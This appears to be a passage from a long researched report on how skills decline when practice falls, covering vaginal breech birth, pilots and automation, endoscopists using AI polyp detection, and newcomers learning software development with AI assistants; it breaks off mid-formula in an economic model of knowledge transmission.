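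Dutch records provide good evidence that the change saved lives. *Term breech deliveries in the Netherlands* (2014) covers 58,320 births from 1999 to 2007. Over that period, the share of planned caesareans rose from 24% to 60%, and deaths around birth fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per 1,000. Among women who still planned a vaginal birth, the rate fell only from 1.7 to 1.6 per 1,000, so the improvement came from more caesareans rather than safer vaginal births.

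That stable rate gives no sign that attendants had become less skilled by 2007. But deaths were so rare that the study could have missed a large change, and many doctors who trained before 2000 were still working.

Doctors performed 338 caesareans for each death they prevented. The trial's estimate of 14 was far lower, partly because it also counted babies saved from serious illness. Each operation also leaves a scar on the womb that can cause trouble in later pregnancies.

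### How the skill ran down

As vaginal breech births became rarer, trainees had fewer chances to learn. By 2018 only 15% of Dutch term breech babies were born vaginally, so a trainee who would once have seen ten such births could expect to see about three. *Does vaginal breech delivery have a future despite low volumes for training?* (Post and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 294 Dutch trainees and new specialists. Of the sixth-year trainees, 65% did not yet have their supervisors' approval to attend a vaginal breech birth alone. All trainees take a national course that covers the skill, but more than half of the respondents thought their training was insufficient.

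Elsewhere the decline has gone further. Of the 417 American trainees surveyed in *Resident Education in Complex Obstetric Procedures* (2019), 21% had ever led a vaginal breech birth, and 74% of final-year trainees said they would not feel comfortable leading one after training. The most recent survey, *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of obstetrics residents towards cesarean delivery–sparing procedures* (Roa, James and colleagues, 2026), covered 744 trainees in seven countries. The share who felt competent was 86% in Ghana and 78% in Uganda, but 7% in Sweden, 5% in Thailand and 2% in the United States. Trainees were rating themselves, but the gap is too wide for differences in modesty to explain much of it. As with the kayaks of north-west Greenland, people in some places still have the skill after others have nearly lost it.

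Doctors can have the skill but not use it, and then they lose practice and don't teach it to anyone. In *Obstetric trainees' experience in vaginal breech delivery*, an early Australian survey by Chinnock and Robson, final-year trainees had attended a median of 12 vaginal breech births and 53% felt confident, but only 11% intended to offer them as specialists.

Keskin (2024), in *A qualitative and quantitative cross‐sectional study on the past, present, and future*, found the same sequence across generations of doctors in Turkey. Of 400 obstetricians, 54% had trained where vaginal birth was the usual approach to at least some breech babies, but only 23% now took that approach. In interviews, senior doctors said they had turned to caesareans mainly because they feared lawsuits. Doctors with less than five years' experience said they had never learned any other way to deliver breech babies.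 Deskilling among the senior doctors had led to never-skilling among the juniors, and Keskin warns that the experience could disappear within a decade as the senior doctors retire.

### Who still needs it

Caesareans cannot replace the skill completely, because staff sometimes discover a breech baby only during labour. *Impact of point-of-care ultrasound and routine third trimester ultrasound* (Knights, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) found that two English hospitals had missed 14% and 16% of term breech babies until the mother was in labour, her waters had broken or she came in to have labour started. After the hospitals began scanning every woman late in pregnancy, the figures fell to about 3%. Reducing late discoveries this way may be easier than keeping every doctor and midwife proficient in breech birth. In hospitals without routine scans, staff can still find out too late to prepare. Clyde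 & Co's *MNSI Safety Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of an English safety notice, warns that in advanced labour there is little scope to plan a caesarean or bring in staff with breech skills.

Some women also prefer a vaginal birth. Walker, Spillane and colleagues cite studies in which 25% to 58% of women with a breech baby preferred one, depending on how staff explained the options. Others give birth where nobody can perform a caesarean. *Footling Breech Delivery in an Emergency Department Without Obstetrical Services* describes one such case and notes that emergency doctors rarely see complicated births. In *Improving Comfort in Obstetric Skills of Emergency Medicine Residents*, 25 of 32 trainee emergency doctors had never seen a vaginal breech birth, and only one felt comfortable handling one.

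Outcomes can be very bad where care is poor, though lack of skill is seldom the only cause. *Prevalence and Perinatal Outcomes of Singleton Term Breech Delivery in Wolisso Hospital* found 161 deaths per 1,000 term breech cases at an Ethiopian hospital. It suggests that many women arrived late, that the hospital lacked clear rules for choosing who should attempt a vaginal birth, and that attendants intervened before enough of the baby's body had emerged. Only the early intervention is plainly a failure of hands-on skill.

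In Britain the best indication comes from lawsuits. *How safe is it to plan a vaginal breech birth* (Walker, Das and colleagues, 2023) reports that vaginal breech births are only 0.3% of all births, but badly managed ones account for 12% of obstetric negligence claims for cerebral palsy, forty times their share. Breech babies face higher risks however they are born, and NHS Resolution's *Five years of cerebral palsy claims* cautions that such claims are a small and highly selected group of incidents. The claims show that mistakes in these births can be disastrous, but not whether such mistakes have become more common since 2000.

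A rough calculation suggests that the harm from lost skill would have to be large to cancel the benefit of the caesareans. The Dutch change prevented about 0.6 deaths per 1,000 breech births. If staff discovered 150 of those 1,000 babies late, as the English hospitals did before routine scanning, the loss of skill would have to cause four extra deaths per 1,000 late discoveries to cancel the gain. If routine scans left only 30 late discoveries, it would have to cause 20 extra deaths per 1,000. The calculation leaves out injuries and women who choose a vaginal birth, but it supports the view that the switch was right overall. It also shows that the remaining risk falls on the few babies who cannot be delivered by caesarean in time.

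### Bringing the skill back

Several professional bodies, including the British and French colleges, now support vaginal breech birth as an option again, according to *Impact of implementation of a breech clinic in a tertiary hospital*. Staff who can attend one are hard to find. OptiBreech counts people as proficient if they have completed its training, attended at least ten vaginal breech births, including some with complications, and attended three in the past year. They must also help to teach.

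Walker, Spillane and colleagues tested whether National Health Service hospitals could provide proficient attendants for vaginal breech births. They first wanted one at 90% of births, but several hospitals had so little experience that this would be difficult or impossible. They therefore asked only for someone who had completed the training. Thirteen hospitals recruited 82 women, 40 of whom gave birth vaginally. Someone with the training attended 35 of these births, and someone fully proficient attended 27. None of the 82 babies died. Four went to neonatal care, one with a serious adverse outcome.

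Courses and simulators let staff rehearse the movements, but they do not seem to replace experience of real births. In one of the four cases, the baby's emergence was delayed even though the attendant had completed the training. The researchers paused recruitment at that hospital until its staff could have more face-to-face training. Proficient staff also followed the recommended technique somewhat more consistently than staff who had only done the course, although the numbers were small.

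Later results are encouraging but don't establish whether the approach is safe. Walker, Das and colleagues reported no severe illness among the babies of 97 women who planned a vaginal breech birth with OptiBreech, and 3 cases among those of 77 women who did not. They estimate that detecting a real difference in such rare outcomes would take thousands of births. A Belgian hospital that introduced a specialist team raised its rate of vaginal breech birth from 4.3% to 43.5%, with no significant change in admissions to neonatal care.

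### Fewer people, more births each

Specialist teams can keep the skill alive by having the same people attend the few remaining births. Before joining OptiBreech, five of the hospitals had 61 vaginal breech births between them in two years, or about six per hospital per year. If each hospital had 30 doctors and midwives who might be on duty, and whoever was working attended the birth, each person would attend one about every five years, far below the standard of three a year.

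If each hospital instead reserves its six births for two people, both can meet the standard, but two people cannot cover every night and weekend. If all five hospitals send these women to one centre, the same 30 births a year can keep ten people proficient there. They can share a rota, and they can watch and learn from one another, which gives the skill a larger effective population than five isolated pairs would.

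Learners also need supervised practice at vaginal breech births. One leading OptiBreech hospital took a year and nine months to bring its first additional team member to proficiency. Walker, Spillane and colleagues estimate that training a senior midwife with little experience costs £10,213, about half of it for time at ten supervised births. A proficient colleague has to be available for these births, so training would cost much more and take much longer if hospitals waited until the last proficient staff had retired.

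A small team is also fragile. One local leader stepped down after a baby was seriously harmed, and three senior midwives left their hospitals partly because of resistance from the doctors in charge. Members spent an average of more than three days and six nights on call for each birth, mostly without pay for the waiting.

Concentrating breech births among specialists also gives other staff less practice, and a fast labour can leave no time to reach a specialist. In OptiBreech, one baby was born at home with no attendant, and another was born before the trained attendant reached the hospital. *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience*, from a specialist centre in Frankfurt, accepts that most maternity units need not offer planned vaginal breech births, but argues that every obstetrician should be able to handle an unexpected one. OptiBreech's specialists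 try to meet both needs by teaching the regular staff at the births they attend.

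## Pilots and endoscopists: experts who practise less because a machine does the work

Many obstetricians lost the skill of delivering breech babies vaginally because they stopped attending most such births. Airline pilots still fly, and endoscopists, the doctors who look inside the gut with a camera, still examine patients every week, but machines now do part of the work. The number of pilots and endoscopists can hold steady while their ability to work without the machines declines. The evidence for such a decline is fairly good for some piloting skills and mixed for endoscopists.

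### Flying without the computer

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, and its flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and directs it along the route the pilots entered before departure. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what pilots could still do without these systems. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots through two sessions in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer.

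All 16 pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, turned off. The group still controlled the aircraft well by hand. As they neared the airport, the pilots strayed from their assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the differences were not statistically significant.

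When the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they did worse with partial automation than with none. They missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by the flight director with the automatic throttle on, but in only 2 of 32 with neither aid. Casner and colleagues suspected, from similar errors earlier in the flight, that some pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves when the autopilot is off.

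The pilots did much worse at keeping track of their position, planning the next step and working out what had gone wrong. They had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight management computer, and to identify instrument failures after the researchers had secretly disabled the usual warnings.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 |
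| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Hold course with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed reading is wrong | 15 |

Only one of the 16 pilots navigated the whole way without an error. The others could still use the equipment, and 15 of the 16 could tune a beacon, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. When the altimeter went wrong, all 16 remarked on it, but five never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their altitude.

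Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure a decline directly. Some of these pilots may have been no better at diagnosing a false reading twenty years earlier. But the results match those of a 1971 experiment, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Those pilots could still control the aircraft, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and doing the mental work of navigation. Physical skills seem to last if people learn them thoroughly at the start, while thinking skills seem to need frequent practice.

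Pilots can get some of that practice by following and checking what the computer does. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered most from the flight made more navigation errors and had more trouble with the airspeed failure. Casner and colleagues inferred that pilots who watch the automation closely keep their skills. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the result could also mean that inattentive people navigate badly, whatever they did in earlier flights.

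Hand control may be less secure than these results suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand on basic instruments, and they concluded that automation erodes fine control. This is compatible with the findings of Casner and colleagues, who counted a speed error only when a pilot was off by more than 10 knots, and an altitude error only beyond 300 feet. A pilot's flying could therefore become noticeably rougher without adding to their error count. They also described their pilots as rusty.

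### Air France 447 and the rules on practice

The crash of Air France flight 447 is the one people most often blame on faded flying skill. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the Airbus's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the two co-pilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed readings there. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, because the airline had relied on automation at high altitude without teaching them to manage there without it.

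Regulators have long accepted that flying skills need practice. American rules in 2014, as Casner and colleagues describe them, let a pilot go almost two years without flying before losing the right to fly without passengers under visual flight rules. For flight on instruments, which takes more mental work, the limit was six months. But limits on inactivity do little to preserve the skills of a pilot who flies every week with the computer on. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots regularly switch off the autopilot and fly by hand, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). This might do little for the skills that simulator tests showed had faded most, because a pilot can steer by hand while the computer still does all the navigation.

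### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test, because doctors record their results before and after they get an AI system. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks through the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes any they find. The AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor is looking. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If two doctors examine similar patients, the one with the lower rate has probably missed some adenomas. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

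In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

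In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

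The doctors did not seem to miss more of the most dangerous growths. They found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods, and found cancer in six examinations in the first period and eight in the second. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a moderate change.

It is much harder to say what caused the fall. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking,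 which might have settled the question. They also had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In these, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone a few months earlier. If dependence on the system were the only change, they should have done at least as well with it as they had earlier without it. The lower rate suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

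Budzyń and colleagues use the same figure to suggest that many randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have already become used to its help. Anyone who compared only days with and without AI after the system arrived would credit it with a gain of about three percentage points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the doctors using it were finding no more than they had before it arrived.

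A much larger American study avoids most of this problem because it compared hospitals that had AI with others that did not. It covered 269 endoscopists at 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities with the system and 547 at 97 facilities without it (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Detection rose by four percentage points where doctors had AI and fell slightly elsewhere (AGA, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). So AI probably helps doctors find more adenomas. But assisted detection doesn't measure unaided skill, and a hospital that tracked only its overall rate would see an improvement even if its doctors were getting worse at working without AI.

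### Lost skill or lost attention?

Lack of practice seems a poor explanation for why the Polish doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth. Three months is a very short time to lose a skill built over decades, and the doctors kept practising. They did 648 diagnostic examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first.

A change in how the doctors searched is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to having help become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when an AI system was running, which could mean they were waiting for it to mark something. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Osmani asked whether the doctors had lost skill or only changed their habits.

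A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor has lost the habit of searching carefully or the ability to recognise a flat, pale growth, but the cause matters for the survival of the skill. A doctor who has lost only the habit can probably resume it quickly and can still teach a trainee how to search, while one who can no longer recognise the growth can do neither.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may sensibly pay less attention to spotting them and more to exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. It is a reasonable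 account of what could happen, but the Polish data contain no sign of the compensating improvement it predicts. The doctors found fewer adenomas without finding more advanced ones. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions.

### Studies that found no loss

Two later studies found no decline in unaided detection. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that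 the polyp is an adenoma.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but their rate afterwards was no better or worse than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a rough calculation from the published confidence interval shows that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%, almost as large a drop as in Poland.

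Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The decline might therefore fade once doctors stop expecting help. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the system. It did not raise their detection rate, and some of the doctors found its alerts distracting. If so, they had little to lose when it was removed, and the study may not show what would happen to doctors who depend on AI.

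*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers the longest record, three years at a Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI and doctors worked in both kinds of room. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had been best at the start kept their higher rates. The doctors in Poland also alternated between working with AI and without it, so differences in the amount of unaided practice probably do not explain why only the Polish rate fell.

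In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East also point out that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. They suggest that the system draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. That explanation is likelier, but it weakens their main finding, which depends on the groups being alike.

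Reviewers of this research are cautious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the results for colonoscopy inconsistent. The news article *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) says the Polish study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", but a before-and-after comparison at four centres cannot establish that much.

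### After years with the machine

Most of these studies are too short to show what happens to people who rely on a machine for much of their career. Lenharo describes a rare exception, which did not involve AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. This looks much more like real forgetting than the change in Poland does, but the study concerns one group of accountants, and their system did whole tasks rather than offering advice.

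The results for pilots and accountants may look worse than those for endoscopists because the flight management computer and the accounting system did the work, and people stopped doing it. None of the 16 pilots still practised navigating by radio beacons alone. The colonoscopy system only highlights possible polyps, and the doctor still has to steer the camera, examine the lining and decide what to remove. An AI system that made the diagnosis and wrote the report would be more like the flight management computer, so the colonoscopy studies may underestimate its effect on unaided skill.

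None of these studies tested whether practice restores experts' unaided skill after it has measurably fallen. The Norwegian results could equally reflect a quick recovery or no loss at all. The kind of practice may also matter. In the simulator study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

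Lenharo cites a 2026 survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The surgeon Nabil Chehade offers a more hopeful precedent in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* He once feared that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. A profession can thus stop needing an old skill, as engineers stopped needing the slide rule. But the new methods took years to become good enough, and in the meantime patients needed surgeons who had learned open surgery.

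### Counting people who can still do the work

All 16 pilots in the simulator held licences and flew for a living, so any count of the profession would include them. Nearly all could still control the aircraft by hand, but only one could navigate the whole approach without a significant error. That is a harsh standard, and a few days of practice might have restored the skill in many of the others. Still, how many of them count as practitioners depends heavily on which skill someone tests. An airline checking whether it has enough people to keep a skill alive, or to teach it again, would have to count separately for each skill.

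Among the endoscopists the change was one of degree. They could all still do a colonoscopy, but as a group they did it less well. Learners in Henrich's model copy the best practitioners, which makes the results from the four Polish centres uncomfortable:

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Rate afterwards, on days without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
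| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The two best centres fell furthest, and the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 18 percentage points to about nine. Afterwards, the best centre did slightly worse than the average centre had before. Budzyń and colleagues warn that some of this may be regression to the mean, since a centre that had an unusually good three months by chance would tend to fall back anyway. Regression would explain the narrower gap but not the fall in the overall average.

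If AI does lower the skill of the best practitioners towards that of the rest, trainees will have less to gain from seeking them out, and adding more doctors of the same kind will not help much. Skill would also decline faster than in Henrich's model, where it falls only as one generation replaces another. Experts could get worse mid-career, and their trainees would then fall short of a lower standard.

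RAND did not count submarine designers as mentors once they had spent more than a year away from new designs. Hospitals do not yet have a good basis for a similar limit, because studies disagree on whether doctors who use AI lose any lasting skill. Until longer studies settle that, the only way for a hospital to find out how many of its endoscopists are still skilled enough to mentor others is to switch the AI off from time to time and record what they find without it.

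## Software development: whether newcomers still become experts

The pilots and endoscopists had mastered their work before they began to rely on machines for part of it. Newcomers to software development, the profession that has adopted AI most, are using it while they learn. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days while one engineer supervised. The code was for Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, which Anthropic had bought the previous December.

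A training pipeline is the sequence of study, junior work and supervision that turns newcomers into experts. It can fail if students choose other subjects, employers stop hiring beginners, or the beginners who are hired let AI do the work they would have learned from.

### Fewer students, fewer junior jobs

Fewer American students are studying computing. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in the field was 12.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 12.3% lower at two-year ones, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Graduate enrolment in the field fell by 10.4%. Total enrolment in all subjects hardly changed, and enrolment in health subjects grew. The decline in computing seems to be speeding up, since the drop at four-year institutions had been 8.4% in the spring (Fortune, 2026).

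The decline follows a long boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025, still nearly twice the 2015 number. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and only 34 in the year below. If enrolment settles at its 2015 level, the profession will have lost little, but nobody yet knows where it will settle.

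The best evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed at the start).

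Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more were dismissed or resigned. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Where they mainly use it to support their own work, employment is flat or rising. The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, so it is not an estimate for software developers. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

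Critics proposed other causes as soon as the first version appeared in 2025. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation has weakened because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

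In *Generative AI*, a study published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people as other firms. The French study therefore doesn't support the idea that AI is shrinking the workforce as a whole, but its findings about beginners are similar to those of the American study.

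Other findings raise more doubt about whether AI is the cause. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, and that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a Head Topics report of November 2026.

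It is fairly clear that fewer young people are entering occupations exposed to AI in the United States and France, but much less clear how much of this is due to AI. The survival of a skill depends mostly on how long the decline lasts. If a weak economy caused it, employers will probably hire again when business improves, but they have no such reason to if AI does junior work more cheaply.

### An illustration: what a long fall in entry would do

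A calculation with invented numbers shows how slowly a profession would notice. Suppose 3,000 people enter every year and each works for 30 years, so the profession has 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 practitioners. Of these, 60,000 are seniors, meaning they have at least ten years' experience. Now suppose entry falls to 600 a year and stays there.

| Years since entry fell | All practitioners | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
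| 0 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 78,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 66,000 | 60,000 |
| 15 | 54,000 | 48,000 |
| 20 | 42,000 | 36,000 |
| 30 | 18,000 | 12,000 |

For ten years the number of senior developers doesn't change, because the people who didn't enter the field would not have become senior yet. Employers can find experienced staff as easily as before, and may save money by training nobody.

Recovery is also delayed. Suppose that after 15 years employers see the problem and entry returns to 3,000 a year. The number of seniors still falls for another ten years, from 48,000 to 24,000, while the new recruits gain experience. The profession doesn't regain its original size until 45 years after entry first fell.

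Actual studies have not found a fall in entry close to four-fifths. A lasting fall of one-fifth, close to the American gap, would leave 72,000 practitioners after 30 years, so the profession would be smaller but hardly dying out. The calculation assumes that nobody leaves early or joins mid-career, and that everyone who enters learns the work. In Henrich's model, however, the harm would start with the first small intake, because the effective population includes learners but not seniors.

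### Learning with an assistant at hand

Beginners who do find a job may still learn less from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding faults in it and understanding the ideas behind the library.

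The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was widest in finding faults and narrowest in reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read plenty of code, but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to work out what was wrong. The plant operators Bainbridge described also learned by making corrections themselves.

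How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Asked AI again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
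| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Let AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked AI only about concepts, and so took its advice but produced the work themselves (complement use), scored almost as well as those without AI. Most people who let AI produce most of the work (substitute use) learned little. But the two highest scorers also let AI write the code, and seem to have learned from it by asking questions afterwards. The groups were tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the good scores may partly reflect how curious they already were.

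The trial has other limits. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. It measured how well programmers picked up one new library in an hour, so it is weak evidence of whether a beginner becomes an expert over ten years. The developer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. It does not prove that, but it shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn less about it. The trial also used an older assistant that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which leave them less to think through.

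Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In an early trial run, 35% of the participants told not to use it did so anyway. After a stricter warning in the next run, about a quarter still did. They switched to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check for AI use. An employer who wants to know what juniors can do unaided would have to monitor them just as closely.

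A larger trial in schools found harm from one kind of assistant and not from another. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), a paper on how AI affects a Google mentoring programme for newcomers to open-source software, cites it alongside Shen and Tamkin's. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some high-school students an unrestricted assistant while they practised mathematics. Others had a tutor built to give hints and hold back the answers, and a third group had no AI. Both AI groups did much better in practice. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the unrestricted assistant scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, while those with the tutor did about as well. (This 17% is a share of the other students' score, so it isn't comparable with the 17 points in the programming trial.)

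Other studies found that people kept their skills. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists, for example, were no worse after researchers took their AI away. Shen and Tamkin also describe two studies in which people's gains from AI did not last. In one, people wrote better at work with AI, but not when they wrote alone. In the other, consultants without technical training could do data science only while they had AI. So AI does not always weaken learning, but none of these studies found that an ordinary assistant leaves people better at working unaided. Employers who want juniors to learn would probably have to choose the tool and the way of working for that purpose, which takes time.

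### Why employers may train too few people

A firm that will need senior developers in ten years has a reason to train juniors now. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the economist Ide explains why that reason may be too weak. In Ide's model, people spend the first half of their career as novices and the second half as experts. Experts can give routine tasks to novices or machines. Novices who do these tasks accept lower pay in return for seeing how the expert works. They later become as skilled as the best expert they worked with, or more skilled if they have a better idea of their own.

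Suppose an expert can either take on an unpaid trainee or buy a machine that would produce $10,000 a year more. The expert's teaching would add $50,000 to the trainee's later earnings, so both could be better off if the trainee paid for the place. But the trainee has no savings, and no bank will lend against future skill. The expert therefore buys the machine, which is a sensible choice for the expert, but society loses more than the expert gains. This loss is most likely with the best experts, because their teaching is worth the most.

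Ide estimates the effect on long-run economic growth, in percentage points a year, as

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

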